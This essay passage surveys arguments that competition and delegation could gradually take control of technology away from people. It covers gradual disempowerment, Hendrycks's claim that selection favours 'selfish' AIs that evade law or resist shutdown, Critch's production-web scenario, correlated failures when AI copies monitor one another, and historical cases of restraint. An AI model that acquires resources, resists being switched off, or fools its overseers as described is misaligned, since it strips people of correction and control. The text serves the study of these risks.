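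Erden is right that nothing in the nature of machines makes the loss of oversight inevitable. But people would have to make the choice he describes collectively, and the argument from competition is strongest where they have no way to do so. Price calls those responsible for humanity's course "a very large and poorly organized committee".

### A point or a slope

Some of these writers expect the threshold to be a specific moment. Loveless (2012) writes in *The Intelligence Stairway*, a report on the Cambridge lecture, that people could lose control of the future as soon as a machine can take control of its own destiny. *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012), an essay on CSER's website, repeats Vinge's answer when asked whether computers will ever be as smart as people: "Yes, but only briefly." On this view, machines would surpass people almost as soon as they equalled them.

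In the Palladium interview, Tallinn describes a different view held by the engineer Eric Drexler, who is known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler thinks it may be a mistake to separate a period in which people develop AI from a later one in which AI develops itself, because people and AI tools already improve AI together. Tallinn's example is a Google programme in which AI systems helped to design other AI systems. The machines' share of the work can grow year after year, with no single day on which people hand it over.

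Reports of what Tallinn said differ on whether the previous stair has been reached. According to 33rd Square, he said that human technology had largely replaced evolution as the main shaper of the future, but Loveless reports him as saying that the Earth was only approaching this step. If it is unclear whether a change on that scale has happened, people might not notice the next one.

Tallinn's view of the threshold changed. In 2012 he thought the more practical way to avoid catastrophe was to confine AI systems to narrow domains, so that they could not replace people as the drivers of progress. In the later interview he said that a dangerous system might not need to be fully general, and used the term "transformative AI" for systems that change the world without matching people at everything. If a system can take over while lacking some human abilities, a rule against general intelligence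 would still allow it.

The slope is more plausible for the work and for most of the choices. The six steering decisions can pass to machines at different times, and the calculation above suggests that frequent decisions would go first and the choice of aims last. But the ability to reverse the process could disappear abruptly, when the last people who could do the work retire or when people can no longer switch a system off. Butler's test puts the threshold at the point where people could no longer undo the arrangement if they tried, and a society could pass it in a year when nothing else seemed to change.

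### Accepting the transfer

People who agree that human decisions will stop being decisive disagree about whether this would be bad. The economist Robin Hanson would rather think of AI systems as humanity's descendants than as its greatest threat. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses*, he says AI replacing people may be part of the natural evolution of civilisation. He expects capitalism and competition to continue, and he is more worried that humanity will lose its ability to evolve culturally.

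Giving control to AI systems resembles giving it to descendants in that parents accept that their children will one day run things, and previous generations had no veto over the present one. But children usually take over as their parents age, whereas people might lose their say to AI systems in the middle of their lives, along with their own children. Children also resemble their parents without anyone having to arrange it, while whether AI systems would carry on anything that people value depends on how people build them.

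Butler offered a more comfortable version, in which people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off than in their wild state. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He acknowledged that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. He also claimed that the human practice of eating meat had made animals much happier, which suggests that he was not entirely serious about the comparison.

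Tallinn considers one form of survival "even worse" than destruction. In it, machines understand what people are but have a distorted view of what people want, so people remain alive without controlling the future. His example is a machine told to make people happy that measures happiness by counting smiles, and therefore sedates everyone and fixes their faces in a grin.

A third group would accept the transfer on conditions. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, argue that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Such control could consist of giving the machines the right aims at the start, without people making the steering decisions afterwards. Tallinn, in *I invest in AI. It's the biggest risk to humanity*, describes the good outcome similarly, as AI systems that care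 about the future as people might if they were smarter. Even then, he writes, "we are about to replace ourselves as the drivers of the future". He thinks such good futures are a very small part of what could happen.

His old circle at Cambridge has sounded more hopeful. In *We need the best of human intelligence*, published in The Long and Short, Price, Rees, Russell and Tallinn suggest that later generations may live in a "Machinocene", an era shaped by machines as the present one is shaped by people. They say the task of making the best of the transition falls to humanity as a whole, since no single institution, corporation or country could manage it.

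Elon Musk accepts the transfer for a different reason. According to International Business Times UK's *Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years*, he told The Economist in July 2026 that people would no longer be in charge of the world in ten years. He put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, thought great abundance more likely, and saw no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. Evidence about AI can do little to refute Hanson's acceptance, which rests largely on his values, but Musk's depends partly on the factual claim that nobody can stop the competition, and he runs one of the competing companies.

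## The argument from many machines with no single one in charge

Competition could take decisions away from people even if no machine sought power and no company wanted that result. In the multi-agent picture, this would happen through the small choices AI systems make for their different owners.

Suppose a drug company's planning agent has to choose between research on tuberculosis and research on a skin condition. An insurer's agent approves treatments faster when the trial data arrive in a standard form, and an investor's agent favours projects that show results within a year. The skin condition research does better on both criteria, so the planning agent picks it. Each agent has made a sensible choice for its owner. If thousands of companies use similar agents, medical research will shift towards conditions with quick and easily measured outcomes, although nobody decided that it should.

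Human insurers and investors already steer research in much the same way. But they also fall ill, vote and have relatives with neglected diseases, so they sometimes question why nobody is working on a disease such as tuberculosis. According to the multi-agent argument, this kind of correction would weaken as machines replaced people in the chain. The argument adds detail to the part of the five-step argument where competition turns greater ability into authority.

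### Handing over one decision at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence as AI replaces them step by step, without any seizure of power. They think economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting. They also steer them without trying, because all three need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

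In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies therefore mostly make what people want to buy, and they need people to make it. If machines did the work, wages would shrink as a share of the economy, and people would have less power as customers unless governments redistributed income on a scale that none has tried.

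Firms have good reasons to hand decisions to AI systems. They avoid the delays of human oversight, and they can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes apply to human workers but barely to software. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and students will stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, even if the machines can't do it yet. That would make delegation harder to reverse, because the people who might later have taken the work back would never have learned it.

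*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), describes how a company could gradually stop overseeing its AI. At first, people check the system's output carefully. After months or years of finding nothing to correct, the company drops the checks to save money. Its instructions also become vaguer. A company whose AI has produced good advertisements from detailed briefs may ask for a new campaign based on past successes. To carry out such open-ended instructions, the AI may need a bank account, authority over other AIs and the power to hire and fire. The company has then handed over planning, judging and allocation, one after another. If the instruction becomes "find new ways to make money", it has also handed over most of the choice of aims, though no manager proposed giving up control.

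States face similar temptations. A government that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind a rival that doesn't, and AI officials, if they work as intended, won't take bribes or build up power bases of their own. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can listen less to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in the same position. The comparison suggests a tendency at most, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, though it was already one before then.

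The paper doesn't discuss research, but its reasoning applies to it too. Governments fund work on tuberculosis partly because sick citizens can't work or pay taxes, and companies fund it because somebody will pay for the drug. If neither depended on human health, voters could still demand the research, but governments and companies would no longer have these reasons to fund it without being asked.

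All this assumes that machines can replace people in nearly every kind of mental work. As long as some essential work still needs people, they have bargaining power. But early prosperity wouldn't prove that people were safe. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include in their paper, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

### Selection among firms and machines

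Hendrycks argues that competition would work on AI systems as natural selection works on organisms. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Things without DNA can meet these conditions, as web browsers do. Google's Chrome spread so successfully that Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same underlying technology. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions because many developers will build different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

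An invented example shows how selection among firms could work. Firms that delegate every decision to AI start with 1% of total output, and their output grows 20% more each quarter relative to the rest. If $s_t$ is their share after $t$ quarters, then

$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 1.2^{t}.$$

Their share reaches half when $1.2^{t} = 99$, which takes about 25 quarters, or a little over six years. It is 4% after two years, 16% after four, 45% after six and 94% after ten. Someone who looked at the figures in the second year could reasonably conclude that full delegation was a curiosity. This growth in share doesn't require the other firms to shrink or change their minds, only to grow more slowly.

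The change in a single quarter is

$$\Delta s = \frac{0.2\,s(1-s)}{1+0.2\,s}.$$

This formula is a special case of the Price equation, which describes how traits spread in general and which Hendrycks cites to show that selection doesn't depend on biology. The formula reflects all of Lewontin's conditions. If every firm is the same, $s(1-s)$ is zero and nothing changes. If delegation brings no advantage, the 0.2 becomes zero and again nothing changes. The formula also holds only if firms keep running themselves the same way from one quarter to the next.

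The outcome depends heavily on the advantage staying at 20%. With an advantage of 5% a quarter, the delegating firms would need about 24 years to reach half of output, and with 2% they would need 58. If the advantage began at 20% and halved every year, because the easy savings came first, their share would level off at a little over 4%. The example also assumes that no regulator intervenes, that customers don't mind, and that no delegating firm ruins itself through a mistake that a person would have caught. Finally, it assumes that other firms don't copy the method. They probably would if it worked so well, which would speed up the process.

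This kind of selection would hardly threaten the five-day yearly review of aims in the earlier calculation. If one group of firms stops for the review while an otherwise identical group never stops and grows 5% a quarter, the second group would need about 1,700 years to go from 1% to half of output. Even then, the delegating firms might do less than half of the research, because they might mostly make products such as cement.

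Hendrycks also claims that selection would favour "selfish" AI systems, meaning ones whose behaviour helps them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend it. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it. An agent built into all of a company's daily operations will outlast one that the company can easily switch off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, gives the example of AIs that help people build more intelligent successors that are harder to understand. These AIs count as selfish because they reduce human control over how their successors work inside. If such successors sold well, AI research would move towards systems that nobody could understand.

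Hendrycks compares two chess programs as evidence that competition already makes AI less safe. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself by playing millions of games and became much stronger, but its reasoning is hard to understand. The field did move toward stronger, less transparent methods. But people chose those methods knowing they would be harder to inspect, so the case shows that people will give up some transparency for performance. It doesn't show that they have lost control of selection.

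Selection by breeders turned wolves into dogs, and selection might likewise produce AI systems that suit people as long as people pick which ones to keep. Hendrycks answers that buyers select for what seems useful. Developers train AI systems on human approval, so where people can't check an answer, a system may do better by telling them what they expect to hear. This is a good answer only for work that buyers can't judge. Hendrycks also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition on which the process depends.

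### The production web

Machines that deal mainly with one another could add to this pressure. Suppose a contract passes through ten companies, each of which takes a day to approve it. The first company to automate its approval saves one day in ten. Once nine have done so, the tenth company's day is almost the entire delay, and the other nine have a strong reason to replace it. Keeping human approval therefore puts a company at a greater disadvantage as others automate, even if its staff work as fast as before.

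The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which this goes all the way:

1. Software companies sell "management assistants" that study a firm's cash flows and communications and recommend decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly.
2. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so the software sweeps through nearly every industry.
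3. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with one another because they close deals faster. With robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it.
4. One of these firms develops an assistant that writes software, including better versions of the management assistant. Within a few years almost all the human workers have left, with very generous retirement packages.
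5. Banks are too slow for the web, so its firms pay one another in purely digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so a legal system that looks for harm to consumers finds none.
7. People eventually agree that the firms are pursuing the wrong objectives, but by then they depend on them too much to shut them down.

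In Critch's scenario, the machines then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive. People lose control of technology much earlier. They lose control of planning in the fourth step, when the software starts to improve itself, and by the sixth the people nominally in charge can't judge the results. The firms also start to build different things, because their main customers are now other automated firms.

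Critch then changes details of the story, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the strict ones give way. He calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it tends to run its course whoever carries out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. People swap places at the front, and someone may wander off and catch up, but the group still gets there. If Critch is right, correcting or closing one company won't help much, because another will do the same job. He therefore wants to reduce the pressure to compete as well as make individual systems safe.

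The versions all end alike because Critch wrote them that way, so they show only that such a process is conceivable. It is also unclear why governments wouldn't stop it. A handful of them have authority over most of the world's large companies, and they have regulated companies for much smaller reasons than human extinction. An honest AI adviser would presumably warn its owner where things were heading. The story therefore requires either that advisers mislead people or that governments hear the warning and still can't agree.

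This objection is strong against the ending but weaker against the loss of control. Governments might unite to save the oxygen supply, but it is harder to imagine them uniting because companies had started to choose their own research projects, especially while prices were falling.

### What people come to want

People could keep making all six steering decisions and still lose control over the direction of technology if machines shaped what people wanted. For example, a parliament might vote freely for a research programme that its members and voters had come to want through years of conversation with AI assistants.

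Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas, habits and values that compete to spread. Until now, all of these could spread only through people. A belief that destroyed the people who held it tended to disappear with them, which set a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. Once AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas, an idea can also spread because machines can easily reproduce it. People will help this along for ordinary reasons. AI companions are patient and always available, machine-made songs and stories are cheap and can suit one person's taste exactly, and anyone who avoids them will have less to talk about with everyone else.

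Their best example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm has been small, as Kulveit and colleagues say, but the case shows a cultural pattern surviving partly inside machines, though Sydney became famous because people found it entertaining.

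It is hard to say when such influence becomes a loss of control. Parents, priests and advertisers have always shaped what people want, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture forms preferences as well as reflecting them. The difference would be that nobody with human needs was exerting the influence. Even then, people might not feel any loss. The paper compares them to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever, while the states around them make most of the decisions.

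### Insiders and outsiders

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asks what a society of machine intelligences would look like from inside and from outside. He considers such a society, with many software agents interacting on ever faster computers, the default form of a singularity. He calls the agents, which might include scans of human minds, "insiders" and ordinary people "outsiders".

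At first, outsiders could follow what was happening. Insiders would supply designs for better computers and for the machines to build them, while people would contribute less and less because they were too slow. For a time, people could record the society's affairs and study them in slow motion, though they would fall further behind every day. Later they could measure only coarse statistical properties, as physicists do with a gas. Insiders might slow down to explain things, but a human brain can absorb only so much. In Hutter's view, connecting brains to computers would only postpone the problem, because the artificial part would do more and more of the thinking until the biological part was no longer needed.

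Hutter supports this with a result from information theory. Data compressed as far as possible look the same as random noise, and a machine society would have good reasons to compress its data. But this shows only that outsiders couldn't read the machines' messages. They could still judge finished products, for example by seeing whether a new drug cured anyone, but they wouldn't know what else the machines had considered and rejected.

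Whether outsiders would be in danger depends on how the society grows. If it turns a fixed amount of matter into better computers, people may be left living alongside a society they can't understand. If it turns more and more matter into computers, it will compete with people for resources, and Hutter thinks people could probably do nothing but flee. He notes that computing already grows in both ways.

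If the insiders' thoughts and surroundings sped up together, they would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. Inventions and fashions would still seem to arrive at a normal rate. So the machines might not notice a moment when they took charge, any more than people would.

Hutter also expects people to lose control over such a society's goals once AI systems build further AI systems. Computing resources would be limited, and agents that set out to acquire them would get more and spread, whatever goals their designers started with. Hendrycks made the same selection argument a decade later, and it implies that technology would move towards more computing. Hutter makes an exception for a tightly governed society, though that might need a single powerful government and severe limits on individual freedom. Machines that escaped competition this way would have become something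 close to a singleton.

### A society of people and machines

Other writers expect many interacting intelligences and welcome them. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) imagine people, machines and mixed organisations with very different outlooks forming temporary coalitions, much as open-source programmers do. These coalitions would replace fixed hierarchies such as nation states. The two writers also expect technology to create such abundance that survival stops being a motive, in which case selection would lose most of its effect.

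Hutter expects the opposite, because agents would use up the available resources until these became scarce again. His argument is better because agents that can copy themselves with almost no effort would never have enough computing power, even though there may be enough food for everyone. Abundance would last only if somebody with considerable authority limited the copying.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), from Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team, say they think the familiar idea of a single machine raising itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong, because intelligence has always grown through social organisation. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. They see the same process inside current AI models.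 In their own research, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B argued with themselves from several points of view, and this accounted for their better results on hard problems. This is evidence that argument improves reasoning, but it provides little evidence about who would have authority among billions of agents.

Evans and colleagues foresee eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, in teams that constantly change. One person may direct many agents, or one agent may serve many people. Developers now train AI largely through human feedback, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents and would rather rely on institutions. A courtroom, for example, works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them.

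They want governments to use AI systems to check other AI systems. A labour department's AI could examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could test whether the executive's risk assessments met constitutional standards. Otherwise, they warn, financial regulators will send business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate AI-run trading platforms. This is a fair objection to supervising fast machines with people alone.

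Evans and colleagues say that people "remain in the loop", but they don't explain what would keep them there. A trillion agents would be 125 for every person alive. If each agent made one decision a minute, a person who did nothing but review them would have about half a second for each decision. People would have to work at a higher level, setting rules and hearing appeals, and they would hold that position only as long as others respected it. The paper's own example of a Sumerian scribe shows that someone can be in the loop without steering. Evans and colleagues say he kept the grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy.

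The courtroom example has a similar difficulty. An institution that works regardless of who fills its roles is a benign version of Critch's agent-agnostic process, and Critch says that such processes can protect society. But if it doesn't matter who the judge is, the judge can be a machine. Being able to replace anyone makes these institutions reliable, but it would also let them keep running without any people.

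### Whether the machines would check one another

Many systems can correct one another only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three AI systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they are copies of one model and fail on the same questions, the majority is still right only 90% of the time, so the two extra copies increase confidence in the answer without making it more accurate.

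Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* explains why operators might not notice when copies fail together. The copies all reach the same conclusion with high confidence and none raises an alarm, which is also what happens when they are all right. The problem affects the common practice of using one language model to judge another's work, and it could be widespread because most businesses use models from the same few companies. Copies might also share aims. If a fault in training made one agent too eager to acquire computing power, a copy working for the regulator might not object.

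Shared models also weaken part of the case for pessimism. Hendrycks's argument depends on variation among AI systems, because selection has little effect if they are all alike. But firms using the same model can still differ in how much they delegate to it. Selection among firms could then drive people out of decisions, while the machines would be too similar to catch one another's mistakes.

Machines that restrained one another might still do nothing for people. When European powers met in Berlin in 1884 to settle their rivalries in Africa, they balanced one another's claims with some care, but no Africans took part. A company's AI and a regulator's AI could likewise reach a stable compromise that served both organisations and ignored everyone else's interests.

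Kulveit and colleagues raise a related doubt about the checks that economies, states and cultures place on one another. These systems can influence each other for harmful purposes as well as good ones, as when tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes. Using one system to repair another can also create a new problem. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would make up for lost wages, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. And the incentive to replace people exists in all three systems, so there may be none left that can correct the others.

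Evans and colleagues' proposal addresses some of this. They want governments to create balance rather than expect it to appear by itself. Governments would build AI systems with values such as due process and equity written in, and would set branches of government against one another, as the American founders did. Systems built by rival institutions for different purposes should share fewer faults than copies bought from one supplier. People would also fill some of the roles, so not all the bargaining would be between machines.

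Hendrycks says mixed groups of people and machines may do better at first, but once machines are superior at everything, adding people would be like adding toddlers to a jury. The arithmetic supports him when the machines err independently. If a person who is right 60% of the time, and also errs independently, replaces one of the three systems above, the majority's accuracy falls from 97.2% to 91.8%.

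The same person becomes valuable when the machines are three copies of one model, because the person would disagree with 60% of the copies' wrong answers and another copy would disagree with none. The person would also dispute 40% of the right answers, so this check is useful for a few important decisions but too disruptive for routine ones. It also depends on people judging independently, which they would not do if they had learned what to think from the same models.

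Both sides want institutions that keep people involved. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at machine speed. But they expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, since firms and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of human control. Evans and colleagues describe the institutions in more detail but don't say what would protect them from competitors that operate without such institutions. A law could protect them if it bound every competitor, as drug regulation does within a country, but no authority can impose such a law on all countries.

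## What the history of technology shows about who steers it

In both arguments so far, people control technology now and later lose that control. If nobody steers technology today, machines cannot take control from people, and AI would change less than these arguments imply. Some twentieth-century thinkers believed that people had already lost control of technology.

### Technology that runs on its own logic

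The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the best-known case that technology advances without anyone steering it, in a 1954 book that appeared in English as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean every method that people have worked out rationally to get the most efficient result, in fields from factory work to propaganda. He argued that nobody really chooses such methods. Once engineers can show that one process yields more per hour than the others, people have to adopt it even if they prefer a slower one. Techniques also combine, so each new one makes others possible, and progress continues without anyone planning it. In Ellul's view, morality and politics had come to adapt to technique much more than the reverse.

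Ellul's argument is close to the claim that anyone who keeps people involved in decisions is at a competitive disadvantage, but it doesn't depend on AI. It has a gap, because "most efficient" has no meaning until someone chooses what to measure. A factory designed to minimise cost will look different from one designed to minimise injuries, and a law can make the owners take injuries into account. Ellul's reasoning therefore applies better to planning the work than to choosing its aims.

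In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described how people might also lose control of their aims. He used the term "reverse adaptation" for organisations adjusting their ends to suit the means they already have. A space agency that has reached the Moon, for instance, may look for another mission that needs its rockets. Winner also wrote of "technological drift", in which people introduce many technologies for narrow purposes, the technologies interact in ways nobody foresaw, and society changes in ways nobody chose.

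Neither Ellul nor Winner thought this was inevitable. Ellul wrote in the foreword to the American edition that his forecast would fail if enough people became aware of the danger and asserted their freedom. Winner proposed "epistemological Luddism", a practical version of Butler's test in which people disconnect a technology for a while to find out how they depend on it. A hospital, for example, would learn more about its dependence on a scheduling program from a week without it than from a written policy that the staff are in charge.

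Drift and reverse adaptation show that people often steer technology badly. But they are still steering it if different decisions would lead to different technology, and on a few occasions people have clearly decided against something they could have built or kept using.

### Three technologies that people restrained

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to pause the experiments that worried the group most, such as putting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria. About 140 people, most of them scientists, then met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive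 outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, the main funder of the scientists' research, enforced their decision by making similar rules a condition of its grants.

As far as anyone knows, biologists observed the pause. The rules loosened within a few years as experiments revealed no special danger, and in 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. Asilomar changed how and when biologists did this research far more than it changed their goals. It also did not restrain the Soviet Union, whose secret weapons programme genetically engineered dangerous microbes.

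Governments went much further with the chemicals that destroy ozone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. It first required countries only to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required rich countries to stop production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change.

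Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and countries have phased out almost all of the chemicals it covers. In one serious lapse, emissions of a banned CFC rose after about 2012. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the findings were published. Some of the replacement chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

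The Montreal Protocol partly answers the worry that no authority can impose a law on all countries, because it shows that countries can bind themselves and make staying out more expensive than joining. But the conditions were unusually good. Few companies made CFCs, they could develop substitutes at a bearable cost, and scientists could detect cheating by sampling the air. Governments have had far less success with fossil fuels, which almost everyone uses. Sampling the air also would not reveal whether a laboratory lets an AI agent choose its experiments.

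Limits on human cloning have held with much weaker enforcement. After Scottish researchers announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and dozens of countries banned the practice. Governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research, so instead of a worldwide treaty, the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration in 2005. The United States still has no federal ban. Yet nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person.

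Cloning research continued. Scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018. People had blocked the cloning of children and let the rest of the technology develop. But the ban faced little pressure, because few people wanted a cloned child and the method often failed in animals. The biophysicist He Jiankui showed how easily one person can break such a norm when he announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

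Ellul's theory fits the ozone case badly, since CFCs were cheap and effective and companies gave them up anyway. He could reply, correctly, that experts merely replaced one technique with another, but switching to a less harmful technology is a change of direction. A better reason for caution is that all three cases are successes and mostly involve decisions to release or to stop. They show that people can sometimes refuse a technology, but not that people usually choose well among the technologies they accept.

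### The resistance that gradual scenarios leave out

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) uses this kind of history to argue against accounts in which people slowly lose power. He mainly criticizes the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He objects that both consider only feedback that worsens the danger, such as the pressure on firms to automate once their rivals have. He argues that the same events would also provoke people to resist.

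Jedlička describes several ways this could happen:

- **Reinterpretation.** People respond to what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. If the public blames AI for layoffs, its anger will fall on AI companies even where bad management was the real cause.
- **Organised resistance.** English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI. Skilled professionals who now fear for their jobs may be better at organising than earlier workers were.
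- **Conflict between groups.** People whose income depends on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", while those who lost work or independence could form an opposing movement.
- **Differences between countries.** The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so they may not all follow the same path.

He borrows an image from the military historian Alex Roland, who says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People with enough money can also hire others to open a door, as governments do when they fund weapons research.

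The Luddites are an awkward example, because they lost. Parliament made breaking the machines punishable by death and sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites. The threshing-machine riots worked better. The authorities punished the rioters harshly, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale for many years.

Strikes and revolts get their power from the need for human workers and soldiers, which Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to end. This gives them a stronger reply than the defeat of the Luddites. Jedlička notes that their scenario assumes AI-enhanced security forces would contain a revolt, but he doesn't show that those forces would fail.

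The earlier example of firms that delegate every decision to AI can include both sides of this dispute. Those firms began with 1% of output and grew 20% faster than the rest each quarter. Suppose strikes, boycotts and new rules reduce that advantage by $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the firms' share of output. Resistance is then weak at first, when there is little to resist, and weak again at the end, when the firms need almost nobody outside. The remaining advantage is

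$$a(s) = 0.2 - s(1-s),$$

which is zero when the share is about 28% or 72%. If people resist from the start, the share rises to 28% and stays there. If they do nothing until the share has passed 72%, which takes about seven and a half years, resistance slows the firms but can't stop them. People who began to resist after seven years would succeed, and people who began after eight would fail.

The strength of the resistance is invented, and if it were a quarter weaker, it would never stop the firms. But the example shows how both views could be right about different periods. Jedlička is right that leaving out resistance can change the predicted result from a modest change to a complete takeover, and Kulveit and colleagues are also right that people have to resist while they still have something to withhold.

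People might resist early because they fear that machines will take control. Jedlička calls the result a "social singularity", a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity. It could happen before any machine reaches superhuman intelligence. He reserves the term for responses strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest or slow regulation alone wouldn't count. Predicting that machines will take control could therefore provoke people to prevent it.

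He allows that people might instead ignore the warnings, or that a government might crush the opposition and leave the developers stronger. Expecting a breakthrough can also make each country hurry to get there first. Developers paused some training in 2026, but in response to actual incidents, so the pauses are not clear examples of the effect he has in mind.

In a social singularity, human action would change the direction of technology, so it is almost the opposite of a loss of control to machines. But people would not necessarily be in control. Customers who start a bank run change what happens to the bank, but they may lose the savings that most of them wanted to protect.

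### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, that its effects will take decades, and that it does not determine its own future. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity.

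To argue that change will be slow, they divide it into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms adopt the products, and society reorganises itself around them. Progress at the first stage doesn't remove delays at the others. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity brought factories little extra productivity. The large gains came after owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

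Errors also slow adoption. A hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which helped it detect cases that doctors had already noticed.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their work controlling AI. They accept that requiring a person to approve every action usually fails, because either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, automatic shutdowns and actions that people can undo. They also doubt that competition always rewards carelessness. In self-driving cars, Waymo had the best safety record and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold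 its self-driving unit. Steamboats and meatpacking were dangerous until regulation made companies pay for the harm they caused. Their essay leaves out military AI, where competition may be hardest to regulate.

This is good evidence against a sudden loss of control across the whole economy, but weaker evidence against a gradual one, since electricity did eventually reorganise the factories. Car crashes are much easier to see than badly chosen research aims. The delays are also shortest where AI developers use AI in their own research, because the company that invents the method also adopts it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) acknowledged that the question of how to adapt had reached their field first.

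Critics have mostly attacked the claim about control. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) discusses the essay's comparison with earlier general-purpose technologies. He accepts that AI will change employment slowly, but thinks its dangers are different because new abilities can surprise even the developers. In his view, this can justify governments stopping companies from releasing products.

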